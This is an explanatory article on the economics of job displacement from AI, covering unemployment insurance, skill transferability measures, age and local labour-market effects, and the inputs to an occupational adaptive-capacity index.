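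These estimates cover only people who have already lost a job, and less educated Americans lose jobs more often. Brookings (2022) found that workers without a bachelor's degree were 67% more likely to be displaced between 1989 and 2019. They could therefore bear more of the total cost even if each lost less. AI may change this, because the jobs most exposed to it tend to require more education.

### What unemployment insurance replaces

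American unemployment insurance replaces a larger share of pay for lower-paid workers, provided that they qualify. States set their own formulas, but a typical one pays about half of a worker's former weekly wage *w*, up to a ceiling *B*:

$$\text{share replaced} = \frac{\min(0.5w,\ B)}{w}$$

California's ceiling was $450 a week in 2025, which a worker reached at a wage of $900 a week. Above that, the benefit stayed the same however much the worker had earned:

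| Former annual pay | Weekly benefit | Share of pay replaced |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $288 | 50% |
| $46,800 | $450 | 50% |
| $80,000 | $450 | 29% |
| $120,000 | $450 | 19% |

Ceilings vary a great deal. In the same year, Florida paid at most $275 a week and Massachusetts more than $1,000.

In California, Ruth would lose about four-fifths of her pay while looking for work, and Omar would lose half of his. Losing a smaller share of his pay does not make Omar's search easier, because $288 a week in benefits may not cover his rent, and Ruth has had more chance to save. Benefits also don't make up for lower pay in the next job.

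Many people who lose their work get no unemployment benefits. Workers must have earned a minimum amount over roughly the previous year, which excludes many recent graduates and some people with few or irregular hours. The self-employed normally don't qualify, so a freelance translator who loses her clients to AI usually can't claim anything. States also generally refuse people who quit without good cause or were fired for misconduct. Some people never apply, and others are still looking for work when their benefits run out. Protection is weakest at both ends of the pay scale, because some of the lowest-paid workers get nothing and the highest-paid get a small fraction of their old wage.

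### Should income count towards adaptive capacity?

Manning and Aguirre leave income out of their main index, although they acknowledge that it may matter. They chose components based on empirical support and available data. The survey that supplied their savings figures also records income, so conflicting evidence is a more plausible reason for the omission than lack of data.

Leaving pay out of the index avoids having to decide whether high pay should raise or lower the score. It also avoids counting one advantage twice, since better-paid people tend to have more savings, which the index already includes. And because high-paying occupations tend to be more exposed to AI, treating high pay as an advantage would almost automatically make the most exposed workers look more adaptable.

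Leaving income out of the index matters because income affects how fast a household can rebuild its savings and how far its pay can fall before it struggles to buy necessities. Two occupations with the same typical savings get the same score for wealth even if one pays twice as much. The index also doesn't measure whether someone's pay is much higher than other employers would offer.

Average income by occupation would not fix that last problem. In the data that Kogan and colleagues used, about 58% of the variation in pay was between people in the same occupation and industry. Papanikolaou argues that each component's weight should reflect how much it protects workers from the harm of displacement. By that standard, the level of pay should probably count as a cushion, and any part of it that other employers would not match should count as a risk. Measuring that risk would require data on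 individual workers and on how much of their skill they could use elsewhere.

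## What makes skills usable in another job?

How close a displaced worker comes to her old pay in a new job depends largely on which of her skills the new employer can use. Economists use the term "general human capital" for skills that raise pay almost anywhere, such as arithmetic or clear writing. "Specific human capital" raises pay in one firm, occupation or industry and loses value outside it. For example, a claims processor's mastery of her company's software is specific to that firm. Her knowledge of which documents a flood claim requires would be useful to any property insurer, but not to a hotel.

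Early human capital theory treated skills as useful either everywhere or at a single firm. Later research found that many skills fall in between. *Industry- and occupation-specific human capital*, a study of workers whose firms had closed, found that wages fell more for people who changed both industry and occupation than for those who changed only one. But a change of occupation can be a small step, such as from carpenter to cabinet maker, or a complete break, such as from carpenter to baker.

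### Tasks that carry over

That comparison comes from *How General is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2008), a draft of an influential article on how far skills carry over between occupations. It argues that people get better at tasks, such as negotiating or repairing things, and that most tasks are useful in many occupations, though occupations combine them differently. Someone who changes occupation therefore keeps more skill if the new job has a similar mix of tasks. Gathmann and Schönberg call this skill at tasks "task-specific human capital".

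The simplest version of their model has two tasks, analytical and manual. A worker's productivity in occupation *o*, in logs, is

$$\ln S_{o} = \beta_o T^{A} + (1-\beta_o)\,T^{M}$$

*T*ᴬ and *T*ᴹ are the worker's skill at analytical and manual tasks, and β is the occupation's weight on analytical tasks. The distance between two occupations is the difference between their βs, and the share of skill a worker keeps from the old job is one minus that distance. A worker who moves from an occupation with β = 0.75 to one with β = 0.5 keeps 75%, so ten years in the old job count as seven and a half in the new one. A worker who moves from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none.

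To test the idea, they used four rounds of a German survey, each of which asked 30,000 employees which of 19 tasks they did at work. They combined the answers with social security records on the careers of more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001, and studied West German men. Men who changed occupation moved to more similar work than they would have if they had spread out in proportion to the size of each occupation. Their old wages also predicted their new ones better after a move to similar work than after a move to less similar work.

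Gathmann and Schönberg used the same data to estimate how much displacement lowers wages. A graduate with ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3% of their wage by moving to similar work (closer than 90% of the moves people made) and 30.1% by moving to very different work (further than 90% of moves). These figures are predictions from regressions on workers whose plants had closed, not the average losses of people who made such moves. Gathmann and Schönberg regard both as lower bounds because the calculation leaves out the loss of a job that suited the worker unusually well. In the published article, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) attributed up to 52% of wage growth to task-specific human capital.

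### Calculating skill distance

Real occupations involve more than two tasks or skills, so researchers give each occupation a list of scores, one for each skill, and compare the lists. The usual formula is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are two occupations, and *a*ₖ is the score of occupation *a* on skill *k*. The top of the fraction is large when both occupations score high on the same skills. The bottom removes the effect of one occupation scoring higher overall. If no score is negative, the result lies between 0 (no skills in common) and 1 (the same skills in the same proportions). Skill distance is one minus the similarity.

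Three invented occupations, scored from 0 to 10 on three skills, show how it works:

| | Record-keeping | Customer contact | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims processor | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Payroll clerk | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Care aide | 1 | 4 | 8 |

For the claims processor and the payroll clerk,

$$\frac{8\times 6 + 4\times 3 + 1\times 2}{\sqrt{8^2+4^2+1^2}\;\sqrt{6^2+3^2+2^2}} = \frac{62}{9\times 7} \approx 0.98$$

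For the claims processor and the care aide,

$$\frac{8\times 1 + 4\times 4 + 1\times 8}{9\times\sqrt{1^2+4^2+8^2}} = \frac{32}{9\times 9} \approx 0.40$$

The figure for the payroll clerk and the care aide is 34/63, or about 0.54. The claims processor is therefore at a distance of 0.02 from payroll work and 0.60 from care work. In the German data, where the scores were the shares of workers who did each task, the average distance between occupations was 0.24. Paper processing and printing were the closest pair, at 0.002, and banking and unskilled construction work were the furthest apart.

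How similar two jobs look depends on which skills are on the list. A list of only three doesn't distinguish knowledge of insurance from knowledge of payroll tax, so the two clerical jobs look almost identical. A list of nineteen tasks distinguishes jobs better, but the tasks are still broad. In the German survey, 34% of bakers reported teaching or training others, and the formula counts that as overlap with schoolteachers.

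Cosine similarity also ignores the overall level of skill. If a junior claims job scored exactly half as high as the claims processor's job on every skill, the similarity between the two would be 1, even though a processor who moved to the junior job would leave half of her skill unused.

Researchers give an occupation a single transferability score by averaging its similarity to all other occupations, usually with more weight on those that employ more people. Manning and Aguirre do this with O\*NET ratings and also give extra weight to occupations expected to grow.

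### Measures that use actual moves

Another approach is to track how many workers move between two occupations. If many do, the skills presumably transfer. Manning and Aguirre trace this method to a 1984 paper by Kathryn Shaw and contrast it with Russell Ormiston's 2014 measure, which compares the knowledge, skills and abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation.

Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2015) used surveys of displaced American workers from 2004 to 2010 to test whether the similarity between old and new jobs affects earnings. People who found work similar to their old job had smaller earnings losses. The benefit tapered off, so taking a moderately similar job instead of a very different one helped more than taking a nearly identical job instead of a similar one.

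In 2016 the same researchers compared the two ways of measuring transferability. By the overlap in O\*NET ratings, someone leaving business and finance for sales could use 63% of their skills. By the measure based on actual moves, the figure was 4%. Across occupations, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.15. Actual moves depend on hiring as well as skills. Many people move between food preparation and sales, for example, but probably because both hire readily and not because the skills are alike. Few people move into an occupation that has no vacancies, however well their skills would fit. But actual moves also reflect barriers that a list of skills leaves out.

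Both measures of transferability still predicted earnings. Manning and Aguirre summarise the 2016 result as earnings losses 1% to 4% smaller for every 10 percentage points of extra transferability. These are percentages of former pay, so a worker who would otherwise lose 15% of her pay would lose 11% to 14%. The low figure comes from the measure based on actual moves between occupations, and the higher ones come from the measure based on O\*NET overlap. The figures are hard to compare because most pairs of occupations score below 10% on the first measure, so almost no change of destination could produce a gain of 10 points.

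All these estimates cover only people who found work. Those who found a similar job may also have been more employable to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of similarity.

### Moving to more or less demanding work

Two job moves that involve equally large changes in skills can have very different consequences, depending on whether the new work is more or less demanding. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson found that displaced Americans' wage losses were more closely tied to changes in the skills they used than to changes in industry or occupation. The costly changes were mostly moves to jobs that used much less skill.

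Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2024) studied the direction of moves more directly in *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement*. Using German work histories from 1975 to 2010, they compared people whose workplaces had closed with statistically similar people who had kept their jobs. Displacement made workers eleven times as likely to change occupation, so which occupation they move to matters for many of them.

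Researchers measured two kinds of skill mismatch for each job change. Skill redundancy is skill from the old job that the new one does not use, as when a claims processor becomes a filing assistant. Skill shortage is skill that the new job requires and the old one did not, as when a claims processor becomes a fraud investigator.

Neffke and colleagues found that workers who had to learn new skills for their next job returned fairly quickly to the earnings they could have expected without the closure, while those whose old skills went unused stayed on permanently lower earnings. By Manning and Aguirre's account, the first group recovered within seven years.

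Neffke and colleagues report that the mismatch itself, rather than pre-existing differences between workers, explains the difference in recovery. Matching workers on their work histories makes this more credible, but employers can learn things in an interview that social security records don't contain, so the more demanding jobs may still have gone to abler people who would have recovered anyway. Even if ability explains part of the gap, the finding is a good reason not to rely on cosine similarity alone, because that measure gives the same score whichever of the two jobs a worker is leaving.

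The advice to take any job quickly can be risky, because Neffke and colleagues associate jobs well below a worker's skill level with permanent losses.

### When specific skills pay off

Specific skills make displacement more costly, but they can also raise pay because fewer people have them. Eggenberger, Janssen and Backes-Gellner (2019) measured both effects in *The value of specific skills in a globalized world*, using the sudden growth of trade between Germany, Eastern Europe and China after 1990.

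They calculated how specific each occupation's skills were from its distance to every other occupation:

$$\text{specificity}_o = \sum_p \text{distance}_{op} \times \frac{\text{jobs}_p}{\text{all jobs}}$$

Here *p* runs over all occupations, including *o* itself, which is at a distance of zero. An occupation is specific if most of the country's jobs require different skills. A large occupation can still be specific. By this measure, building construction workers had specific skills, while pharmacists, a small group, had fairly general ones.

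The researchers followed West German men who already had stable jobs in 1990 and added up their earnings over the next ten years. Few of these men could have chosen their occupation because they expected the Iron Curtain to fall. The researchers used the growth of the same countries' trade with other rich economies to separate the effect of trade from other changes in German industry.

| Effect on ten-year earnings, as a share of one year's pay | Specific skills | General skills |
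|---|---|---|
| Imports up by €1,000 per worker in the region | −12% | −6% |
| Exports up by €1,000 per worker in the region | +18% | +6% |

"Specific" and "general" mean one standard deviation above and below the average skill specificity. The percentages add up ten years of effects, so a 12% loss averages a little over 1% of annual pay. The difference between regions was much larger. Around Bremerhaven, where imports grew far more than exports, workers with specific skills lost 28% of a year's pay over the ten years, and those with general skills lost 18%. Around Lake Constance, where exports boomed, workers with specific skills gained 50% and those with general skills gained 20%.

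On average, the workers with specific skills did better. A later version of the paper, *The Value of Specific Skills under Shock*, describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. Rinawi and Backes-Gellner found a similar pattern in their research on layoffs. Workers in more specific occupations had longer unemployment but higher wages, according to the Swiss Leading House VPET-ECON's *New paper on transitions after layoffs and the role of occupational skills*.

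Most of the German men were never displaced, and the estimates include people who kept their jobs in struggling regions. The estimates are evidence of how demand affects the value of skills, which matters here because AI could raise or lower demand. If AI does most of what a medical coder knows how to do, years of training in medical coding will be worth little in other jobs. If it makes medical coders more useful and hospitals want more of them, the same training will pay well. Workers whose skills are usable in many jobs have less to gain or lose from either change.

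For workers who have already lost their jobs, specialisation looks more like a handicap. Barany and Holzheu (2025) studied workers in France and the United States and found that, among people with the same level of skill, specialisation tends to lower the value of being unemployed, which depends on the jobs a person can expect to find. Fewer jobs called for a mix of skills close to the specialists' own.

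### Skills on individual profiles

The measures above assume that everyone in an occupation has the same skills. Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026), in *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, measured each person's skills separately. They drew a random sample of about 2.4 million American LinkedIn users who had listed at least five skills before 2022. They took these users' skills from 2020 to 2022 and followed their careers from 2023 to 2025.

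They first mapped 16,753 skills, linking two skills if people listed them together more often than expected by chance. Each link runs from the more general skill to the more specialised one. For example, if most people who list machine learning also list statistics, but few who list statistics also list machine learning, the link runs from statistics to machine learning. An algorithm then sorted the skills into 12 domains, such as healthcare and finance.

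From this map they calculated three scores for each person. Specialisation depends on how many other skills each listed skill leads to. For skill *s*, the share of all skills that one can reach by following the links is its local reaching centrality, or LRC. The researchers rescaled this within each domain and averaged over the *K* skills on a profile:

$$\text{specialisation} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s}\left(1-\text{LRC}_s\right)$$

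Statistics leads to many other skills, so listing it lowers the score. A skill that leads to no others raises it.

Diversity is the effective number of domains that a person's skills cover:

$$\text{diversity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big)$$

Here *p* is the share of the person's skills in domain *c*. Someone with five skills in finance and five in marketing scores 2. Someone with nine in finance and one in marketing scores about 1.4, because the single marketing skill adds little breadth.

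The diversity frontier score compares people who are about equally specialised. Carpanelli and colleagues sorted workers into 100 groups by specialisation and divided each person's diversity by the highest diversity in their group. If the highest diversity in a group is 8, someone with a diversity of 4 scores 0.5. The researchers expected people who score near 1 to be the most adaptable, because they have about as much breadth as anyone with a similar depth of expertise.

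The appendix gives the results for 1.6 million people, after adjustments for age, number of skills, number of connections, industry and other factors:

| Outcome, 2023–25 | Specialisation | Diversity | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | ≈0 | +0.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Move to another role at the same level | +0.07 points | +0.1 points | +0.8 points |
| Same, to a role less exposed to AI | ≈0 | +0.1 points | +0.8 points |
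| Added an AI skill | +0.10 points | −0.03 points | −0.3 points |
| Number of skills added | +0.16 | +0.22 | +1.36 |
| Typical pay in the occupation (log) | +0.16 | −0.24 | −1.63 |

"Points" are percentage points, and ≈0 marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The specialisation and diversity columns show the change associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

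The skill scores had only tiny associations with career moves. People with skill diversity one standard deviation higher were 0.1 percentage points more likely to move to a role less exposed to AI, a move that roughly 3% to 5% of people made. Having one standard deviation more LinkedIn connections was associated with a 2.7-point higher chance of promotion, more than ten times the figure for diversity. The model of promotions explained 26.4% of the variation with or without any of the skill scores.

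Much of the gap between the frontier and diversity figures may come from their units. Carpanelli and colleagues conclude that people close to the frontier had the strongest adaptive outcomes, but the paper describes the frontier score as standardised in some places and as running from 0 to 1 in others. If it were standardised, a one-standard-deviation increase would go with typical pay about 80% lower, which is not believable. More likely, the frontier column compares a score of 0 with a score of 1, a much bigger step than one standard deviation. The frontier figures are also roughly six to nine times the diversity figures in every row, as one would expect if the two scores measured nearly the same thing on different scales.

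The paper's main text reports that people near the frontier were the most likely to add AI skills, but this holds only for the simple averages. The association turns slightly negative once the researchers adjust for other differences between people. The clearest pattern in the table is that specialised people worked in better-paid occupations and people with diverse skills in worse-paid ones, which is consistent with the higher starting pay of specialised workers in Germany. LinkedIn has no data on what individuals earn, so the researchers could not test whether any individual's pay rose or fell.

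None of this is direct evidence about displaced workers. Most people in the sample were in work, and the study did not identify those who lost a job involuntarily. Many of the moves it counts as adaptation were probably voluntary, made by people who could have stayed where they were. A sideways move after a layoff would also count as adaptation, even with a large pay cut. People also choose which skills to list, and those who present themselves as versatile may already want to move. Carpanelli and colleagues adjusted for how often people updated their profiles, but they describe their results as associations, not as effects of having diverse skills.

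### What similarity scores miss

Someone whose job has a high similarity score with another could probably do much of that other job, but she may not be able to get it or want it.

Some jobs require a licence. An experienced paralegal shares many skills with a lawyer but cannot represent clients in court without qualifying, which takes years. A nurse's aide who wants to become a nurse faces the same barrier. The formula averages over all skills, so strong overlap in communication and record-keeping can hide a missing legally required qualification. Measures based on actual job moves reflect these barriers, since few people get past them.

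The formula also omits pay. If the payroll job in the example pays $36,000, a claims processor who earned $50,000 takes a 28% cut despite a similarity of 0.98. That gap may reflect a generous former employer, a union or lower pay for payroll work in general, and a list of skills can't show which.

Employers hire from CVs and interviews. A manager who wants someone with payroll experience may reject a claims processor without asking how similar the two jobs are, particularly if other applicants have done payroll before. Braga's work on reputation suggests that a layoff can add to an employer's doubts. So two workers with the same transferability score can have very different chances of being hired, depending on their previous job titles or on whether someone will vouch for them.

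The jobs most similar to one exposed to AI are often exposed too. AI that can process a claim can probably do much of a payroll clerk's work, since the two jobs use the same skills. In Manning and Aguirre's data, exposure is 54% for insurance claims clerks and 50% for payroll clerks, and both are in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. If AI reduces the number of claims jobs, payroll departments may be cutting back at the same time. Payroll would then be a poor place for a claims processor to look for work, even though it best matches their skills.

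Care work might then be the safer destination, even though its similarity is 0.40 and most of her record-keeping skill would go unused. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that today's transferability scores could mislead if AI made whole skills redundant across many occupations at once. Their measure, like the others, holds the value of each skill at its current level. The German and American studies of displaced workers mostly cover people whose skills were still in demand elsewhere when they lost their jobs.

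## How much do age and place matter?

Two claims processors with the same skills and savings can fare very differently after a layoff if one is 58 in a small town and the other is 32 in a large city. Older workers usually lose more, although some recent research suggests people in their twenties also lose a lot. Living near many suitable employers helps, especially for specialised workers.

### Why older workers tend to lose more

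Someone who has spent thirty years in one occupation usually has more skills specific to it. Retraining is also harder to justify late in a career. Suppose a course costs $20,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $4,000 a year. It takes five years to pay off, which makes sense for a 45-year-old but not for someone who plans to retire in three years. Employers also have less time to recover the cost of recruiting and training someone near retirement. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Brzozowski and Crossley which found that older workers who lost their jobs were less likely to retrain, move or change occupation.

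Farber (2017) used the Displaced Workers Survey, a regular US government survey of people who have lost jobs, and found that the reemployment rate was 16 percentage points lower at ages 55 to 64 than at 35 to 44. Some of the older people who were not reemployed may have been happy to retire. Couch and Placzek (2010) revisited earlier findings from Pennsylvania using Connecticut records, and found that older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger workers. Older workers also tend to earn more before losing their jobs, which complicates the comparison.

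The clearest evidence on moving comes from Germany. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, a draft of their 2020 article, studied 62 mass layoffs in West Germany between 1981 and 2004. Each cut at least 500 jobs, and the average layoff eliminated 1.9% of the jobs in its district. The researchers paired each district with a similar one that had no such layoff, and followed people who had worked in either district for at least three years. Four years after the layoffs, people aged 51 to 65 in the layoff districts were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job than those in the paired districts. Younger people were about as likely to have a job in both groups, largely because those in the layoff districts found work in other districts, while older people rarely moved.

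The 3.4-point figure covers everyone who worked in the district, most of whom kept their jobs, so it doesn't measure how displacement affects older workers. The displaced workers, taking all ages together, were almost 40 points less likely to have a job after four years. Many were over 50 and could take early retirement packages, so some of that gap probably reflects people who could afford to stop working.

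### Do young workers lose more than it seems?

Bartal, Becard and Bertheau (2024), in *Age and the U-Shaped Cost of Job Loss*, argue that losses are high for workers in their twenties, lower for those in their thirties, and then rise again. They measure the loss as a share of what the worker would otherwise have earned over the following 10 to 20 years:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\sum_t (y^0_t - y^1_t)/(1+r)^t}{\sum_t y^0_t/(1+r)^t}$$

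Here *y*⁰ is earnings in year *t* without displacement, *y*¹ earnings after displacement, and *r* a discount rate of 5%, which gives less weight to later years. The U-shape appears in data from the United States, Germany and Brazil. In a model fitted to US data, the loss is about 15% at age 25, 10% at 35, 17% at 45 and 25% at 55.

Most people get their biggest raises early in their careers, so a young worker who is out of a job misses some of them. In the model, young workers also tend to return to insecure jobs, and their skills fade each time they are unemployed. A simulated recession raises the loss at age 25 to 22%.

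The model is less informative about why older workers lose so much. When Bartal and colleagues removed the loss of specific skills at displacement from the model, the cost of job loss fell steadily with age. But they had assumed that this skill loss grows with age, so the result shows the effect of that assumption and is not separate evidence for it.

Like the Pennsylvania study, the research behind the U-shape compares displaced workers only with people who stayed with their employer, in this case for another two years (one in Brazil). This could exaggerate the losses, especially for young workers, who change jobs often. Other evidence is mixed. *Social Security and Life-Cycle Variation in the Cost of Job Loss* (Leenders and Wallenius, 2025) found that earnings losses in Germany generally increase with age. A seminar abstract from IAB, a German employment research institute, describes a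 U-shape in French records, but its model is so similar to Bartal and colleagues' that it may not be independent work.

Even if young workers lose a smaller percentage of their pay, the loss can add up over more years. In this invented example, Nadia and Victor both lose their jobs and earn less until they retire at 65:

| | Nadia, 28 | Victor, 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay without the job loss | $40,000 | $60,000 |
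| Annual loss | $2,000 (5%) | $9,000 (15%) |
| Years until retirement | 37 | 7 |
| Total loss | $74,000 | $63,000 |
| Total loss, discounted at 5% a year | $33,400 | $52,100 |

Nadia loses more in total, but Victor loses more after discounting, because much of Nadia's loss is decades away. Her total also depends on the loss never fading. If the loss ended after ten years, her total would be only $20,000. Kletzer and Fairlie, cited by Manning and Aguirre, found that young displaced men's earnings losses fell from 18.3% to 9.1% in five years.

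Papanikolaou adds that future earnings make up a much larger share of total wealth for young workers than for older ones. A 28-year-old may find a new occupation more easily than a 58-year-old, but more of the younger worker's wealth depends on finding one. Manning and Aguirre treat only older age as a disadvantage in their main index, because the evidence on older workers is better established.

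### Why it helps to live near many employers

A larger labour market can help even if it has no more openings per job seeker. Moretti and Yi (2024), in *Size Matters*, give the example of a computer scientist who specialises in AI. If San Francisco has ten times as many computing jobs as another city, and ten times as many applicants, she is still more likely to find an employer there who needs her specialism.

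They describe a model by Helsley and Strange that places workers' skills and employers' requirements around a circle. What a worker produces in a job falls with the distance between the two:

$$\text{output} = \alpha - \beta\,|x - y|$$

*x* is the position of the worker's skills, *y* is the position of the job's requirements, and β is the output lost per unit of distance. If the circle has a circumference of 1 and *n* employers sit at equal intervals around it, the nearest one is on average 1/(4*n*) away. That distance is 0.05 with 5 employers and 0.005 with 50. Having more employers matters most when β is large, as it is for specialised work. β is small for janitors, who can do the job about equally well for most employers, so the size of the market matters less to them.

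Finding a well-matched job nearby can also spare a worker the loss of skill that comes with changing occupation. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Thick-Market Effects and Churning in the Labor Market*, found that workers in densely populated American areas change occupation and industry less often, including after involuntary job loss. According to Manning and Aguirre, people displaced by plant closings were only 3.3% less likely to change occupation where density was about 2.7 times higher. Younger workers, however, changed occupation more often in dense areas, perhaps because they had more kinds of work to try.

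Moretti and Yi found larger effects. They followed 423,000 Americans who lost their jobs in 120,000 firm closures between 2011 and 2017. They defined a labour market as one industry in one commuting zone, an area within which people typically travel to work, and measured its size by the number of jobs. This table compares a market larger than 90% of the others with one larger than only 10%:

| Outcome in the larger market | High school graduates | College graduates |
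|---|---|---|
| Found a job within a year | +7.3 points | +10.7 points |
| Change in earnings after a year | 7% better | 19% better |
| Moved to another commuting zone | −22.4 points | −24.9 points |
| New job lasted more than a year | +5.0 points | +10.0 points |

(The last row covers only people who found a job within a year.) For most outcomes, the benefits were also greater in industries such as hospitals and airlines, whose workers rarely move to other industries.

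Able people might choose to work in large markets, which would make those markets look better than they are. To limit this problem, Moretti and Yi compared workers from large and small industries within the same commuting zone. The two groups had similar employment and earnings in the eighteen months before the closures. Hidden differences between the workers can't be ruled out, but these checks make it unlikely that they explain most of the gap.

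Because the study's comparisons are within commuting zones, they show the benefit of having many employers in one's own industry, not of living in a dense city. Manning and Aguirre cite the study in support of a density measure that counts all local jobs. A claims processor in a mid-sized city with many insurers could be better placed than one in a much denser city with few, but would score lower on their measure. An industry cluster is also most useful when one employer fails while the others are still hiring, and offers less protection if AI leads all of them to cut the same jobs.

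### How far remote work weakens the case for density

Remote work lets someone in a small town apply to employers across the country. The closures that Moretti and Yi studied all happened before the pandemic made remote work common, and Bleakley and Lin's article also predates that change. Manning and Aguirre argue that location still matters because many jobs must be done in person, professional networks remain local, and many workers can't easily move. They don't estimate how much remote work has changed the importance of location.

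Their first reason is weaker for office jobs exposed to AI, since people can do many of them from home. Remote openings also attract applicants from everywhere, so the small-town claims processor gains competitors as well as potential employers. In the circle model she would still benefit, because having more employers to choose from improves the match even when competition for each job is unchanged. Remote work therefore probably makes density matter less, especially for specialised office workers, who otherwise gain the most from a large local market. It does little for a medical receptionist whose next job will also be at a front desk.

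### Which Swedish workers lost the most

A study of age or place can pick up the effects of other characteristics, because older people have usually been in their jobs longer and rural areas often have more factories. To deal with this, Athey and colleagues considered several dozen characteristics of workers, employers, industries and places together in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*. They studied about 180,000 Swedes aged 24 to 60 who had at least three years in their jobs when their workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. They matched each worker with three similar workers whose workplaces stayed open.

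The aim was to estimate the average effect of displacement on people with a given set of characteristics *x*:

$$\text{effect}(x) = E\,[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

*Y*(1) is a person's earnings in the year after displacement, and *Y*(0) is what the same person would have earned that year if they had not been displaced. Both are shares of the person's earnings before the closure. Because *x* covers so many characteristics, almost no two people have the same *x*, so the researchers needed a way to decide which people to group together.

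They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups with different effects. To build a single tree, the algorithm tries many ways of splitting the workers in two and keeps the split that produces the biggest difference in losses. Suppose displaced workers over 50 lose 40% of their earnings and younger workers lose 18%, while men lose 25% and women lose 23%. The algorithm would split by age, then look for the best way to split each age group, and continue until the workers within each small group had similar losses.

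A single tree can easily reflect chance differences between workers. To reduce this risk, Athey and colleagues used some workers to choose the splits and others to measure the losses, and combined 2,000 trees, each grown from a random part of the data. They also predicted each person's loss using only data from closures at other workplaces. They then ranked people by predicted loss, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared each group's actual earnings with those of its matched workers.

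The tenth of displaced workers with the largest predicted losses earned 46% less than the workers they were matched with in the year after displacement, while the tenth with the smallest earned 5.9% less. Over seven years, the first group lost almost two years' pay and the second about four months' pay. The ranking also held for people who lost their jobs in 2015 and 2016, after the period the researchers had used to build the model.

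Workers with large and small losses differed most in age and schooling. Young workers with a bachelor's degree lost less than 10% of their earnings, while the oldest workers who had not finished high school lost more than 40%. Large losses were also more common in routine jobs, in manufacturing, in sparsely populated areas and among people who had been in their jobs a long time. These factors predict losses but don't necessarily cause them. Age, for example, may matter partly because it reflects years spent in one job.

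The workers with the largest losses mostly stopped working, while those with losses nearer the middle more often took lower-paid jobs. Few people in any group moved to another region because of the closure, unlike the younger Germans in Gathmann and colleagues' study.

Place mattered even after the researchers adjusted for who lived there. The quarter of areas with the largest predicted losses had about a seventh of the population density of the quarter with the smallest, and their unemployment rate was 10.4% compared with 6.3%. Poor local and industry conditions did the most damage to workers who were already likely to lose a lot. People with favourable characteristics had fairly small losses almost everywhere.

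### How much can one characteristic predict?

Athey and colleagues tested how well simple rules would find the people with the largest losses, using closures that they had set aside for the purpose. The table shows the average earnings loss among the people each rule selected:

| Rule for selecting workers | First 5% selected | First 25% selected |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22% | 22% |
| Oldest first | 43% | 33% |
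| Manufacturing workers at random | 33% | 33% |
| Oldest manufacturing workers first | 46% | 36% |
| Causal forest, using all characteristics | 50% | 40% |

Selecting workers by age alone achieves about three-quarters of the forest's improvement over random selection when selecting 5% of workers, and about 60% when selecting 25%. The best rule with two characteristics used age and how routine the job was, but it still did worse than the forest.

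Age is less useful for predicting how much an individual will lose. The worst-affected quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-affected quarter of 55-year-olds who had left school at the minimum age. Even within the same workplace, average losses ranged from 12% in the least vulnerable tenth of workers to 40% in the most vulnerable tenth. A programme that helped only older workers would miss many younger people with large losses and include some older people who would have recovered anyway.

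The Swedish ranking may not apply to workers displaced by AI. The industries with the largest predicted losses were all in manufacturing, while AI mostly affects office work. But shrinking employment and low staff turnover also predicted larger losses among industries outside manufacturing, so office workers could face similar losses if AI shrank their industries. The forest also didn't include data on savings, so it can't show how much savings matter compared with age or place.

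Even when groups differ greatly in their average losses, individuals within a group can differ more. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues studied West German firm closures between 2000 and 2005 (described in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, 2025) and found that observable characteristics explained only a small fraction of the variation in individual losses (*Adjusters and Casualties*, 2025). Most people recovered quickly, and a small number with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average loss. Losses differed widely even between people of the same age, sex and education who had worked for the same firm. Those who lost little had changed industry, occupation and especially region soon after the closure, while those who lost the most eventually made about as many changes, but later.

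## How is an occupation's adaptive capacity calculated?

Manning and Aguirre combine savings, skills, local job density and age into one score for each occupation. They take these figures from separate datasets covering different people, so the score describes occupations and not individual workers.

### The data

| What the researchers need | Where they get it |
|---|---|
| Savings | Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), a Census Bureau survey of household finances, 2022 to 2024 |
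| Age | American Community Survey, 2024 |
| Skills and work activities | O\*NET, 2025 |
| Expected job growth, 2024–34 | Bureau of Labor Statistics projections |
| Jobs by area | Lightcast, 2023 |
| Total jobs in each occupation | Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, 2024 |

These sources classify jobs differently, so the researchers convert everything to an adapted version of the SIPP's list of occupations. They keep an occupation only if at least 15 people in the SIPP worked in it, the other sources cover it, and it has an AI exposure score, although exposure is not part of the index. The exposure requirement removes the leftover categories that government statisticians label "all other". The remaining 356 occupations employ 95.9% of the US workforce.

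Fifteen people are too few to estimate typical savings precisely. In a random sample of 15, the usual 95% confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the fourth-lowest value to the fourth-highest. If those values are $200 and $40,000, the true median could be anywhere between them. Pooling three years of the survey helps, and large occupations have many more respondents. But the SIPP's designers chose its sample to represent the population, not each occupation, so the savings figures for small occupations are unreliable.

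### The four components

**Savings.** The researchers take the median net liquid wealth *W* of people in the occupation and convert it to a natural logarithm:

$$\text{savings} = \log(\max(W, 1))$$

The logarithm makes each doubling of savings count the same, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 adds as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. This makes sense because extra money helps most when people have little. Because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, the formula replaces any median below $1 with $1.

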